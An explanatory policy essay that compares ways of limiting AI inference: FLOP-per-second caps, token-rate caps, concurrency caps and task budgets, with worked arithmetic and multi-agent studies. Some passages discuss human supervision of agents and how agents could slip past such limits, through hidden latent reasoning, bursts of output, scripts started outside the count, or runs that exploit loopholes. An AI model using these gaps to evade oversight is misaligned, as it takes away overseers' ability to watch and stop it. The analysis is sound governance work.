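# Limiting AI by token rate, number of sessions, context length or task budget instead of FLOP per second

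## What does a limit on FLOP per second control, and what does it leave open?

Training an AI model and running it to produce output, which is called inference, both consist mostly of arithmetic. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. FLOP measures the amount of arithmetic, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Some proposals for restraining advanced AI would make it illegal for any AI system to compute faster than a stated number of FLOP/s. Other limits could apply to what the arithmetic is used for: how fast a system writes, how many exchanges it carries on at once, how much text it takes into account, or how much computation goes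 into one job.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. It writes an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before producing the next. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and N is the number of these active parameters. Each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, so a token takes about 2N FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

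A stream is one sequence of tokens being generated by a running copy of a model. The output token rate, r, is the stream's speed in tokens per second, and the concurrency, S, is the number of streams running at once. The context length, L, is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the user's instructions, any documents and everything written so far. The model must process a stream's input before it generates any output, and it caches intermediate results so that it does not have to repeat that work for each new token.

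Providers, the organisations that run models and serve their output, normally group many streams into a batch. Chips have to read the model's parameters from memory at every step, and one reading serves the whole batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time per token on a single chip as either the time to read the parameters or the time to do the arithmetic for all the streams, whichever is longer. In this model, adding a stream does not slow the others as long as the arithmetic takes no longer than the reading.

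### From training to inference

Lawmakers have so far used compute mainly to decide which models to scrutinize, and they have measured training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU and US instruments with the UK's emerging code for frontier AI and found that none of the three attaches an obligation to inference.

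None of these thresholds depends on the computation that a model performs for its users after release, but the rules around them do take some inference into account. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the EU AI Act counts the generation of synthetic training data towards its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A language model that generates such data is doing inference. Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the Code of Practice, which details the Act's requirements for the most advanced models, also obliges developers to account for inference compute.

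Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, has argued that the omission matters. Developers can improve a finished model's answers by using more computation on each question. The model may write thousands of reasoning tokens, which users often do not see, before it answers, or the developer may have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. An early version of his argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of an order of magnitude in pre-training, the long initial stage of training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or roughly 10^27, yet none of the thresholds named above would cover it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes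 a measure of the same form, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which it describes as imperfect.

The exchange rate between inference and pre-training compute in this example is uncertain. Ord relies on work in which ten times more inference compute often did as much as roughly three to ten times more pre-training compute. At those rates, a 10,000-fold increase in inference is equivalent to between a hundredfold and a 10,000-fold increase in pre-training. Many techniques also stop yielding improvements at some point, however much compute is added, although OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Ord has since softened his conclusion, from writing in his early essay that inference scaling "threatens to break" the use of training-compute thresholds to writing in October 2025 that it "complicates" them.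 He wrote that regulators need not abandon the thresholds, because models with large training budgets also gain from extra inference and will probably still include the most capable models.

The threshold could instead include inference compute, but Ord gives a reason to doubt that this would work well. A training threshold singles out dangerous models, while a combined threshold would depend on how someone uses the model on a given day, which he considers harder to govern. A cap on FLOP/s has the same difficulty from the outset, since it applies to whoever runs the model, for as long as they run it.

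### Aguirre's two caps

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) of the non-profit Future of Life Institute argues that governments should prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI. The limits are meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful and from operating too quickly. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a maximum of 10^27 FLOP for the total compute behind any model output and a maximum rate of 10^20 FLOP/s. Both are starting values, open to adjustment.

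Operators would have to report computation of at least 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 100 of the newer B200s, so the cap itself corresponds to about 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. Limits on speed are not yet standard in such plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) catalogued the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found hardware restrictions on the FLOP rate in two.

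A cap on FLOP per second needs a definition of which operations count. Aguirre bases the definition on an output's *compute causal graph*, which is the set of all computations whose results could have changed that output had they been different. The graph includes the model's training and the computation behind any other AI output used as input, but it stops where a human significantly changed the input. *Output Compute* is the total computation in the graph. *Inference Compute Rate* is the computation that goes into the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs. The rate excludes training because both outputs depend on the same training.

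Under this definition, computation counts towards an output if information from it flows into that output, regardless of where the chips are. If an AI agent hands parts of a task to a thousand other streams and combines their results, the computation of all thousand counts towards the final output. But when one person asks a model about tax law and a stranger asks the same model about gardening, neither answer could have changed the other, so the inference behind one does not count towards the other.

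Aguirre's practical approximation is that when a single network does inference at a steady rate, its Inference Compute Rate is about the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. This works if the entire cluster is working on one connected problem, but not in the ordinary commercial case, where a cluster serves many independent users. For example, a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s might run a model with 100 billion active parameters and give each user 50 tokens a second. Under the definition, one user's answer then has an Inference Compute Rate of 2 × 10^11 × 50, or 10^13 FLOP/s. The approximation gives 10^20 FLOP/s, which is ten million times higher. If the law used the definition, a provider could build a cluster of any size as long as its users' streams stayed separate, but if it used the approximation, this cluster would already be at the legal maximum.

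The approximation can also be too lenient. Ord observes that inference is easier to spread across data centres than training. Cooperating streams in ten clusters could therefore form one causal graph that runs at ten times the permitted rate, even though each cluster stays within the cap.

It is unclear which reading a regulator would adopt. Aguirre wants computations to count as connected unless there is a clear reason to think them independent, so a strict inspector could count any streams that share chips as connected. His reporting plan starts with good-faith quarterly estimates and only in later phases requires figures cryptographically attached to each output. A cluster's capacity is much easier to establish than which computations contributed to a given output, so regulators would probably rely on capacity at first.

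How the two caps interact depends on whether the 10^27 FLOP cap covers inference. The chapter applies it to all the computation behind an output, so a connected system running at the maximum rate of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and sooner once its training was counted, unless significant human input cut short the chain of computation being counted. In the implementation appendix, Aguirre applies the cap only to training, so a system could run at the maximum rate indefinitely.

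### What 10^20 FLOP/s permits

The speed of computation and the production of text stand in a simple relation:

FLOP/s ≈ 2N × (S × r + uncached input tokens per second) + attention cost

S × r is the aggregate token rate, the combined output of all streams. If the streams run at different speeds, r is their average speed. Uncached input is text that the model has to process because it has no stored results for it. Attention is the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. According to Epoch AI, the compute that attention needs per token grows in proportion to the length of the context, so the attention compute for a whole text grows with the square of its length.

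Under a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, a model with 100 billion active parameters can generate 5 × 10^8 tokens per second, since each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. This ignores the compute used for input and attention, and assumes the hardware is always fully busy. The provider can divide those tokens among streams as it likes, or run a larger model and generate fewer tokens.

| Active parameters | Tokens per second in each stream | Aggregate tokens per second | Streams |
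|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 50 | 500 million | 10 million |
| 100 billion | 1,000 | 500 million | 500,000 |
| 1 trillion | 50 | 50 million | 1 million |

All three systems compute at 10^20 FLOP/s, so a limit on FLOP/s alone does not distinguish between them. They are also large. One system at the cap, running the smaller model, could process roughly two-fifths of the 1.2 billion or so tokens per second that Google recently reported across all its platforms. Epoch AI thinks Google's figure very likely includes input as well as output tokens. The comparison is loose because the size of Google's models is unknown.

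Realistic workloads reduce the number of streams. Epoch AI models ordinary use as 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output. If none of that input is in the cache, only one in nine of the tokens processed is output, and the 10 million streams in the table fall to an average of about 1.1 million. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can use much more input. Epoch AI's longest case for them has 128,000 input tokens per 1,000 of output, which leaves about 78,000 streams, even before counting the compute used for attention.

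Assuming full use of the hardware also overstates the computation performed. When Epoch AI fitted its model to tests on Nvidia chips, it estimated that the chips reached 65 per cent of their stated arithmetic speed where arithmetic was the bottleneck. When a model is writing output, the bottleneck is usually memory. A legal cap would therefore have to state whether it covers the operations a cluster performs or those it could perform. The approximation by cluster speed counts the operations it could perform.

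At this level the cap barely affects how fast any one stream runs. A stream of 1,000 tokens a second from the 100-billion-parameter model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 1/500,000 of the allowance. A single stream would have to produce 500 million tokens a second to reach the cap, and hardware keeps it far below that speed. The model generates a stream's tokens one after another. A provider can shorten each step by spreading the model over more chips, but the chips then need more time to exchange results. Erdil shows that beyond a certain number of chips each token takes longer, however much the provider spends. In the 2024 data he cites, the fastest services (apart from Groq, which uses custom chips) produced about 400 tokens a second with a model of 8 billion parameters and about 150 with one of 70 billion.

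A cap on FLOP per second limits the total work done per second if regulators measure it over a whole system. Ord notes that if each task comes to need a hundred times more inference, a fixed stock of chips can run a hundredth as many copies of a model, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed, and the AI work done per day falls equally in both cases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists disinformation campaigns, denial-of-service attacks and the manipulation of financial markets among the misuses that more inference compute could assist. Limiting total work is the right approach for dangers that depend on volume, such as flooding a website with requests. But manipulating a market may depend on a few streams that react faster than anyone can intervene, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s leaves room for half a million of those.

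A cap on each system also doesn't limit the number of systems. According to Epoch AI's figures, the racks of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could make up about 420 separate clusters, each at the cap, if their speed is measured in a 4-bit number format. The level of capability that a fixed cap allows can also rise over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he accepts that a fixed limit would not remain useful for long if the most capable systems improved at that rate.

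Chips could count more than FLOP. One hardware control that Aguirre describes is a meter that would license inference in units of time, FLOP "or possibly tokens". A developer can change model size in response to any rule, but four other limits would each directly restrict something else that a FLOP/s cap leaves open. A cap on the output token rate would restrict r, the speed at which any one stream writes. A cap on simultaneous sessions would restrict how many exchanges or agent runs a provider handles at once, though each might contain several streams. A cap on context length would restrict L, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. A task budget would restrict the total tokens, FLOP, money or time used for a single piece of work.

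## What would a cap on output tokens per second restrain?

A rule on output tokens per second could apply to each stream or to a provider's combined output. A cap on r, the output rate of one stream, limits how fast a system can reason and act in sequence. A cap on the aggregate rate, S × r for S streams, limits how much text the provider's systems write. Under an aggregate cap of 1 million tokens per second, a provider could run 20,000 streams at 50 tokens per second or about 1,300 at 750, so a single stream could still go as fast as the hardware allows. Under a cap of 50 tokens per second on each stream, the provider could still generate any amount of text by running more streams.

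For a model of a given size, an aggregate cap works much like a cap on FLOP/s, except that it doesn't count input tokens. A provider could also move to a larger model without using up more of its allowance. The allowance would have to be small for an aggregate cap to restrain dangers that depend on volume. A provider held to 1 million tokens per second could write a million 50-token social media posts in 50 seconds. To stop one customer from flooding a website with comments, regulators would have to cap each customer's aggregate rate and prevent customers from opening several accounts.

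### The case for slower streams

People can follow, check and interrupt an agent more easily if it works at roughly their own pace. Erdil puts human reading speed at about 10 tokens per second. At that rate, a supervisor could read an agent's reasoning as it appeared and step in before the agent acted on it. At 750 tokens per second, the supervisor would need 75 minutes to read what the agent writes in one minute. Aguirre includes a "speed limit" among the controls that chips could enforce, which would prevent a model from running inference faster than a designated authority or the company that sold the chips allowed.

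Companies that sell fast inference advertise it for work in which nobody could check each step. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) suggests assessing financial transactions while conditions are still changing and diagnosing system failures during an outage. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) proposes generating signals for high-frequency trading and automated bidding, with the model responding within milliseconds. A cap near reading speed would rule out all of these applications, both useful and dangerous. It would also slow defenders against cyberattacks, while attackers might not obey it. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), an announcement by a maker of AI chips, recommends fast inference to security teams responding to such attacks.

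The argument for a cap depends on supervisors using the time gained by slowing an agent to watch it, which they may not do. The Cerebras announcement quotes an OpenAI researcher who used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now sees it finish before he can turn to something else. A testimonial chosen by a vendor is weak evidence, but someone who has to wait may start several other sessions and stop paying attention to the first.

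A cap on r also restrains only some ways of using more inference compute. It directly slows what *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* calls sequential scaling, in which a model extends or refines one line of reasoning. Making many attempts in parallel can recover some of the lost time, but a person or program still has to pick out the right answer, and it is hard to divide a proof or debugging session in which each step depends on the last.

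### What sets the speed of a stream

Because a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory for every token, a stream running on one chip has a simple upper bound:

r ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read each second. For short texts, the bytes read per token are roughly the number of parameters the model uses for that token multiplied by the bytes each parameter occupies. Meta's Llama 3 70B uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, and at two bytes each they occupy 140 GB. Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3.3 TB per second, so if it had enough memory to hold the model, it could generate at most about 24 tokens per second. With one byte per parameter, the limit doubles to about 47.

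Two further effects lower the speed in practice. The chip also has to read the results cached for earlier tokens, which take up more memory as the text grows. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, different streams in a batch need different parameters, so with a large batch the chip reads almost the whole model at every step. A provider that wants fast streams therefore keeps its batches small and pays more per token.

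Splitting the model over more chips speeds up its output until exchanging results between the chips takes more time than the split saves. The chips must exchange results several times in each layer. In Erdil's simplified calculation, Llama 3 70B reaches its highest speed, 234 tokens per second, on 26 H100s. That is about ten times the limit for one chip. GPT-4, a much larger model whose design he takes from an outside report, reaches only 56 tokens per second, on 173 chips. As a rule of thumb, the top speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the memory bandwidth.

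Developers can also get more than one token from each reading of the parameters. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If a token has probability p under the large model and q under the small one, the system accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement token. The text then has the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone. When each drafted token has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, a draft of eight yields about four tokens per pass. Erdil estimates that the technique raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost per token by about 12 per cent.

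Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, combined several of these methods in June 2026 to run a model with 1 trillion parameters at more than 1,000 tokens per second. The model ran on a single server with eight commodity GPUs, the general-purpose chips on which most AI runs. A drafting model fills in a block of eight tokens at once. Xiaomi reports that the large model accepts an average of 6.3 tokens per pass in coding, 4.3 in agent tasks and fewer in general conversation. The engineers also stored most of the parameters in 4 bits each, which halves the data to be read for those parameters compared with 8 bits, and rewrote the software to remove pauses between operations.

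Specialised chips raise the memory limit. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and places 44 GB of memory beside the processing cores. Cerebras (2026) gives the memory bandwidth as 21 petabytes per second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100. At this rate the chip could read all its memory in about two microseconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does not fit on one wafer, so Cerebras puts different layers on different wafers and passes each token from one to the next. The system produces up to 750 tokens per second, or one every 1,300 microseconds. Unless the model occupies hundreds of wafers, reading memory takes only a small part of that time, and a regulator can no longer use the formula to work out how fast the stream can run. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has built hardware for a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the blogger Simon Willison reports that it runs at 17,000 tokens per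 second.

Diffusion language models start with a block of placeholders or random content and revise many positions in each pass, rather than writing one token after another. The time to produce a block therefore depends mainly on the number of passes. Inception's Mercury 2 is a diffusion model. *Fastest AI in 2026*, a buyer's guide, gives its speed as over 800 tokens per second, after a wait of more than two seconds for the first token.

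### Speeds in 2026

| Model and service | Hardware | Output tokens per second in one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas custom chip | 17,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Not stated | Over 1,200 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, UltraSpeed | Eight GPUs | Over 1,000 |
| Mercury 2 | Not stated | Over 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras wafers | Up to 750 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fast mode | Not stated | About 150 |
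| Claude Fable 5 | Not stated | About 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | GPUs | About 54 |

The figure for Codex-Spark comes from an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison. The last three figures are estimates based on speed ratios. OpenAI describes Ultrafast as up to 14 times faster than its Standard service, and Cerebras describes Ultrafast as 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times faster than Claude Opus 4.8 in Fast mode. Most of the high figures are best cases reported by companies with a product to sell. Even so, the gap between ordinary and fast services is too large for exaggeration to explain.

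Ordinary services already write at five to seven times reading speed. A cap of 10 tokens per second would slow down every service in the table, and users would wait several times as long for each answer. A cap of 100 would not affect the standard services but would stop the fast ones. That rule would be much easier to introduce, but a supervisor still couldn't read everything an agent wrote. The benefit would be more time to notice that something had gone wrong and stop it.

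A company that hosts a model could easily comply with a cap technically, because it already controls how fast it serves tokens. OpenAI, for example, sells GPT-5.6 Sol at several speeds, and its *Fast mode for API Customers* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed to customers who pay more. But companies have a commercial incentive to offer faster tokens. When Erdil fitted his model to market data, he found that the value of a token to customers rose with roughly the third power of its speed, so doubling the speed would make each token about eight times as valuable to them.

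Models that people run on their own hardware are harder to slow down. Xiaomi has published the parameters of its fast model, including those of the model that writes the drafts, so others can run it themselves. Aguirre suggests enforcing a speed limit by restricting which chips may connect to one another, or by "more sophisticated means". Xiaomi's result counts against restricting connections, because if eight connected GPUs can write 1,000 tokens per second, a limit on cluster size will not keep individual streams slow unless it is far stricter than limiting total computation requires.

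### A token is not a fixed amount of text or work

Models process text as tokens, and developers use different programs, called tokenizers, to divide text into them. The same paragraph can therefore be 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another. Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, estimates three to four characters per token in English and two to three in computer code. A cap of 50 tokens per second would then allow 150 to 200 characters of English per second, or 100 to 150 of code. A developer could output more text under the same cap by training its next model with a tokenizer that treats common phrases as single tokens.

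Regulators could count characters instead, which would make the choice of tokenizer irrelevant. But a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a Latin letter, so a single limit would allow more content per second in some languages than in others. A model could also learn to reason in abbreviations, which would fit more reasoning under the same character limit.

Models already differ more in how much they write than they are likely to differ in how they split text into tokens. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its general index, but Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. At 50 tokens per second, Astra would take nine minutes to write that much and Fable 5.1 would take 26. On an index of coding tasks, Astra used a third as many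 tokens per task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models keep getting more concise, a fixed cap will restrain each generation less. Regulators could set lower caps for models that need fewer tokens for a standard set of tasks, but this would work only until developers trained their models to be wordy on those tasks.

### Computation without written tokens

The cap would have to count reasoning tokens as well as answer tokens. Otherwise a model could reason at 1,000 tokens per second and then deliver its answer at 50. Even if the cap counts both, a model can do more internal computation before it writes each token, which researchers call latent reasoning. One method is recurrent depth, which means sending a token through the same layers several times.

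Thinking Machines released a model of this type, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. It has 24 layers. It runs the first six and the last six once and the middle twelve three times, so each token goes through 48 layers' worth of computation. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the repetition allows the model to reach the right answer with fewer tokens.

The company tested the effect on a research version of the model that let it vary the number of passes through the middle layers. It measured how long a task the model could manage without writing down any reasoning, with length expressed as the time a person would need. According to the Russian news report *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), this time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of successive logical operations, performance kept improving up to ten passes, although training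 had used at most five. When the model did write out its reasoning, the text became shorter with more passes, but the developers judged it still readable. They also found no marked deterioration in tests for hidden malicious behaviour.

This is direct evidence that a token cap can miss additional reasoning, since the horizon more than doubled while the amount of writing stayed at zero. However, the evidence comes from the developer, and a 37-second task is short. Longer work still seems to depend on writing. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that Inkling wrote about 152,000 output tokens per task, against 110,000 for Qwen3.8 27B, which had the same score. Qwen has about five times as many active parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repeating layers. It does suggest that models using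 this technique still needed to write at length in late 2026.

A limit on forward passes, in which a model processes its current input from the first layer to the last, could supplement a limit on tokens but could not replace it. Inkling makes one forward pass per token however often it repeats the middle layers, so the repeats would not add to the count. A model that uses speculative decoding gets several tokens from each pass. With Xiaomi's average of 6.3 accepted tokens per pass, a cap of 50 passes per second would permit 315 tokens of code per second.

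Regulators could count layers instead, so that each token from Inkling would count as 48. Developers could then build models with fewer, wider layers, each doing more computation. Counting the FLOP behind each token would cover both repetition and width, but it would turn the rule into a cap on FLOP/s for a single stream. That cap would treat a small model writing very quickly the same as a large model writing slowly, although only the small model's output would be hard for a person to follow. These counts are also internal to the provider's systems, so they are harder to audit than the output text.

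### Moving work into reading

An output cap does not count the tokens a model reads, which make up eight-ninths of the tokens processed in Epoch AI's example of ordinary use. An operator could raise that share by having a search engine, a conventional program or another model prepare a list of possibilities and supplying it as input, instead of having the model work out the list itself. OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a maximum of 922,000 input tokens and 128,000 output tokens. Reading is also much faster than writing, because a model can process many input tokens at the same time but writes its output in sequence.

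Epoch AI's example has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Under a cap of 50 tokens per second, it would take 20 seconds if the rule counted only output, but three minutes if it counted input as well. Regulators would probably have to raise a combined limit to keep ordinary services usable. At 450 tokens per second the example would again take 20 seconds, but a stream with very little input could then write at almost 450 tokens per second. Separate limits on input and output would avoid this tradeoff.

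A cap that counts input would also need a rule for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored. An agent typically sends its earlier conversation back to the model at every step, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text. Counting cached input would make a long-running agent use up its allowance on repeated text, but excluding it would let an operator load a large body of prepared material before the measurement began. Neither rule would limit software that the agent starts. A model can write a short script in a second or two, and an ordinary computer can then run it thousands of times.

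### Bursts and waiting

The effect of a cap depends on the period over which regulators average the token rate. If the cap is 50 tokens per second averaged over a minute, an agent running at 750 tokens per second can write the full 3,000 tokens in four seconds and then sit idle. By Morph's estimate, a line of Python code may take about seven tokens, so the burst could contain over 400 lines. For someone hoping to interrupt the agent, the length of the burst matters more than the average rate.

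With a one-second window, the largest burst shrinks to 50 tokens. That is still enough for several commands or an order to buy shares, and a fast model would generate them in less than a tenth of a second. Regulators could also require a minimum gap of 20 milliseconds between tokens. Speculative decoding releases accepted tokens in groups, so a provider that used it would have to hold tokens back to comply, even if its average speed were below the limit. Holding them back is simple, but if the provider delays only the display, an agent may already have acted on the finished text. The delay would have to apply before any output could trigger an action. Even then, a model could respond to an event with a single short command sooner than a person could react.

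The measured rate also depends on when timing starts. Suppose Mercury 2 waits two seconds and then writes a 100-token answer at 800 tokens per second. If timing starts at the user's request instead of the first token, the measured rate falls from 800 to about 47 tokens per second, which would satisfy a cap of 50. Timing from the first token prevents a provider from using the wait to offset a burst, but it leaves computation during the wait unlimited.

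An agent may spend much of its time on things other than writing, such as waiting for a web page or running a test, so halving its token rate may not double the time a task takes. Cerebras reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times faster on Ultrafast than on the standard service, although Ultrafast can write up to 14 times as fast. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, writing took up about 88 per cent of the time on the standard service and about 35 per cent on Ultrafast. Halving Ultrafast's rate from 750 to 375 tokens per second would then make the tasks take about 35 per cent longer. If the actual speedup in writing was smaller, writing accounts for more of the time and a cap would have a larger effect. For an agent that spends nine-tenths of its time waiting, halving the token rate would add only a tenth to the total time.

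This matters more if the cap is meant to slow down the work as a whole than if it is meant to allow supervision, because a person can review the agent's plan while a test runs. Regulators could also limit actions per minute, but the work done per action varies as much as the work done per token. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis counted an average of 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra, 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, though Astra scored somewhat lower than Sol. An agent under such a limit would have reason to do more with each action, and a single command can start a program that sends thousands of requests before the agent is allowed its next action.

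## What would a cap on simultaneous sessions restrain?

An operator who cannot make one stream faster can run more of them. A cap on concurrency, S, would limit how many copies of a model work at once. Extra copies let the operator make many attempts at one problem, divide a large job among several agents, or act in many places at once. Some of these uses require the copies to run at the same time, but others depend only on the total number of runs, which the cap would not limit.

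### Many attempts at one problem

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2 per cent, 50 attempts include a correct one about 64 per cent of the time. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on a set of real software bugs called SWE-bench Lite. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with a single attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt worked for 56 per cent of them. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43 per cent.

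Someone still has to find the correct attempt. The software bugs came with tests that could check each fix automatically, but mathematical word problems have no such check. When the researchers went from 100 attempts to 10,000 on these problems with a small Llama model, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when they picked the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, to 41.4 per cent at best. The models in this study are now old, but picking out a rare correct answer is still difficult wherever checking is hard.

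These attempts don't have to run at the same time. If each takes ten minutes, 250 attempts take ten minutes on 250 streams and almost 42 hours on one. A cap of ten streams would stretch the work to just over four hours. That delay could matter to an attacker who has to act before a software update, but it would hardly matter to one who can wait a few days.

The same reasoning applies to rare failures. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that when several organisations run the same randomised agent, perhaps without knowing of each other, it becomes more likely that one copy will exploit a loophole and violate a critical constraint. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, a thousand independent runs would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one such failure, whether they ran simultaneously or over a year.

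### Dividing one job among several agents

Agents that share a job must run at the same time to finish it faster. Whether they do it better than a single agent depends heavily on the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with teams organised in four ways, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The tools, instructions and total compute were the same throughout, so each agent in a team had less compute than an agent working alone.

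On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1 per cent against 34.9 per cent for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which scored 56.8 per cent. The lowest score, 17.0 per cent, came from agents that worked separately and had their answers joined at the end. Crafting an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used their budget to divide up work that one agent could finish in three turns. Across all the tasks and types of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3 per cent.

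Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. On software engineering, where the single agent averaged 52.2 per cent, all four kinds of team scored lower. That result comes from only 20 tasks per configuration. If the pattern holds, better models will reduce the value of teams on today's tasks, and operators will need teams mainly for harder ones.

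Larger teams of agents spend a greater share of their work on communication. The curve Kim and colleagues fitted rises from about 24 reasoning turns for three agents to about 69 for six. They tested no more than nine agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar range in web development, where token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents.

The fixed budget allows a fair test of ways to organise agents, but in practice an operator who adds agents usually adds computation too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's research feature, in which a lead agent sends several others to search at once, did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent in the company's own tests. The feature also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, which Anthropic considers a major reason for the result. A cap on simultaneous sessions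 would prevent the parallel search, but the operator could still use the extra tokens one session at a time.

Newer models can work in larger groups, at least when the work divides easily. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and found 266, using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned to a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because about half of its finds were in code the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the code they had been assigned, the two methods found a similar number per token.

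A second experiment asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours, which required them to fit their work together. With two older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply as the groups grew. Agents running on newer models got most of their changes in, although with two of those models this was largely because the agents kept out of each other's files. All the games were bad. For closely connected work, then, a cap of about ten sessions might hinder an operator only slightly, and a cap of a thousand would not hinder it at all.

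### What parallel work cannot speed up

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that parallel work can save. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among S workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speedup ≤ 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ S)

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours, 90 of which can be divided among agents. Ten agents would need at least 19 hours, a hundred would need 10.9 and a thousand would need 10.1. No number of agents could finish in less than ten hours. A cap that cut the project from a thousand agents to a hundred would therefore delay it by about 49 minutes, while a cap of ten would delay it by almost nine hours.

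The result changes if nearly all the work can be divided. If only six minutes of the 100 hours must be done in sequence, a thousand agents could finish in 12 minutes and a hundred in 66. A concurrency cap therefore restrains divisible work, such as sending fraudulent messages or scanning thousands of separate websites for weaknesses, much more than it restrains a long proof or a research project with many dependent steps.

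In many organisations the sequential part of the work includes people. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Other delays are outside anyone's control. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the company's examples of learning what a drug does over decades of use and waiting for a constitutionally scheduled election. An operator can remove human review, however, and the number of agents then matters more, so a cap would bind hardest on operators who had stopped checking their agents' work.

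### Acting in many places at once

Copies that work on unrelated targets don't need to coordinate, so they avoid the overhead that Kim and colleagues measured. But copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic found that 18 out of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. If the shared choice is a mistake, thousands of copies may make it at about the same time. A cap would limit how many do so before someone notices.

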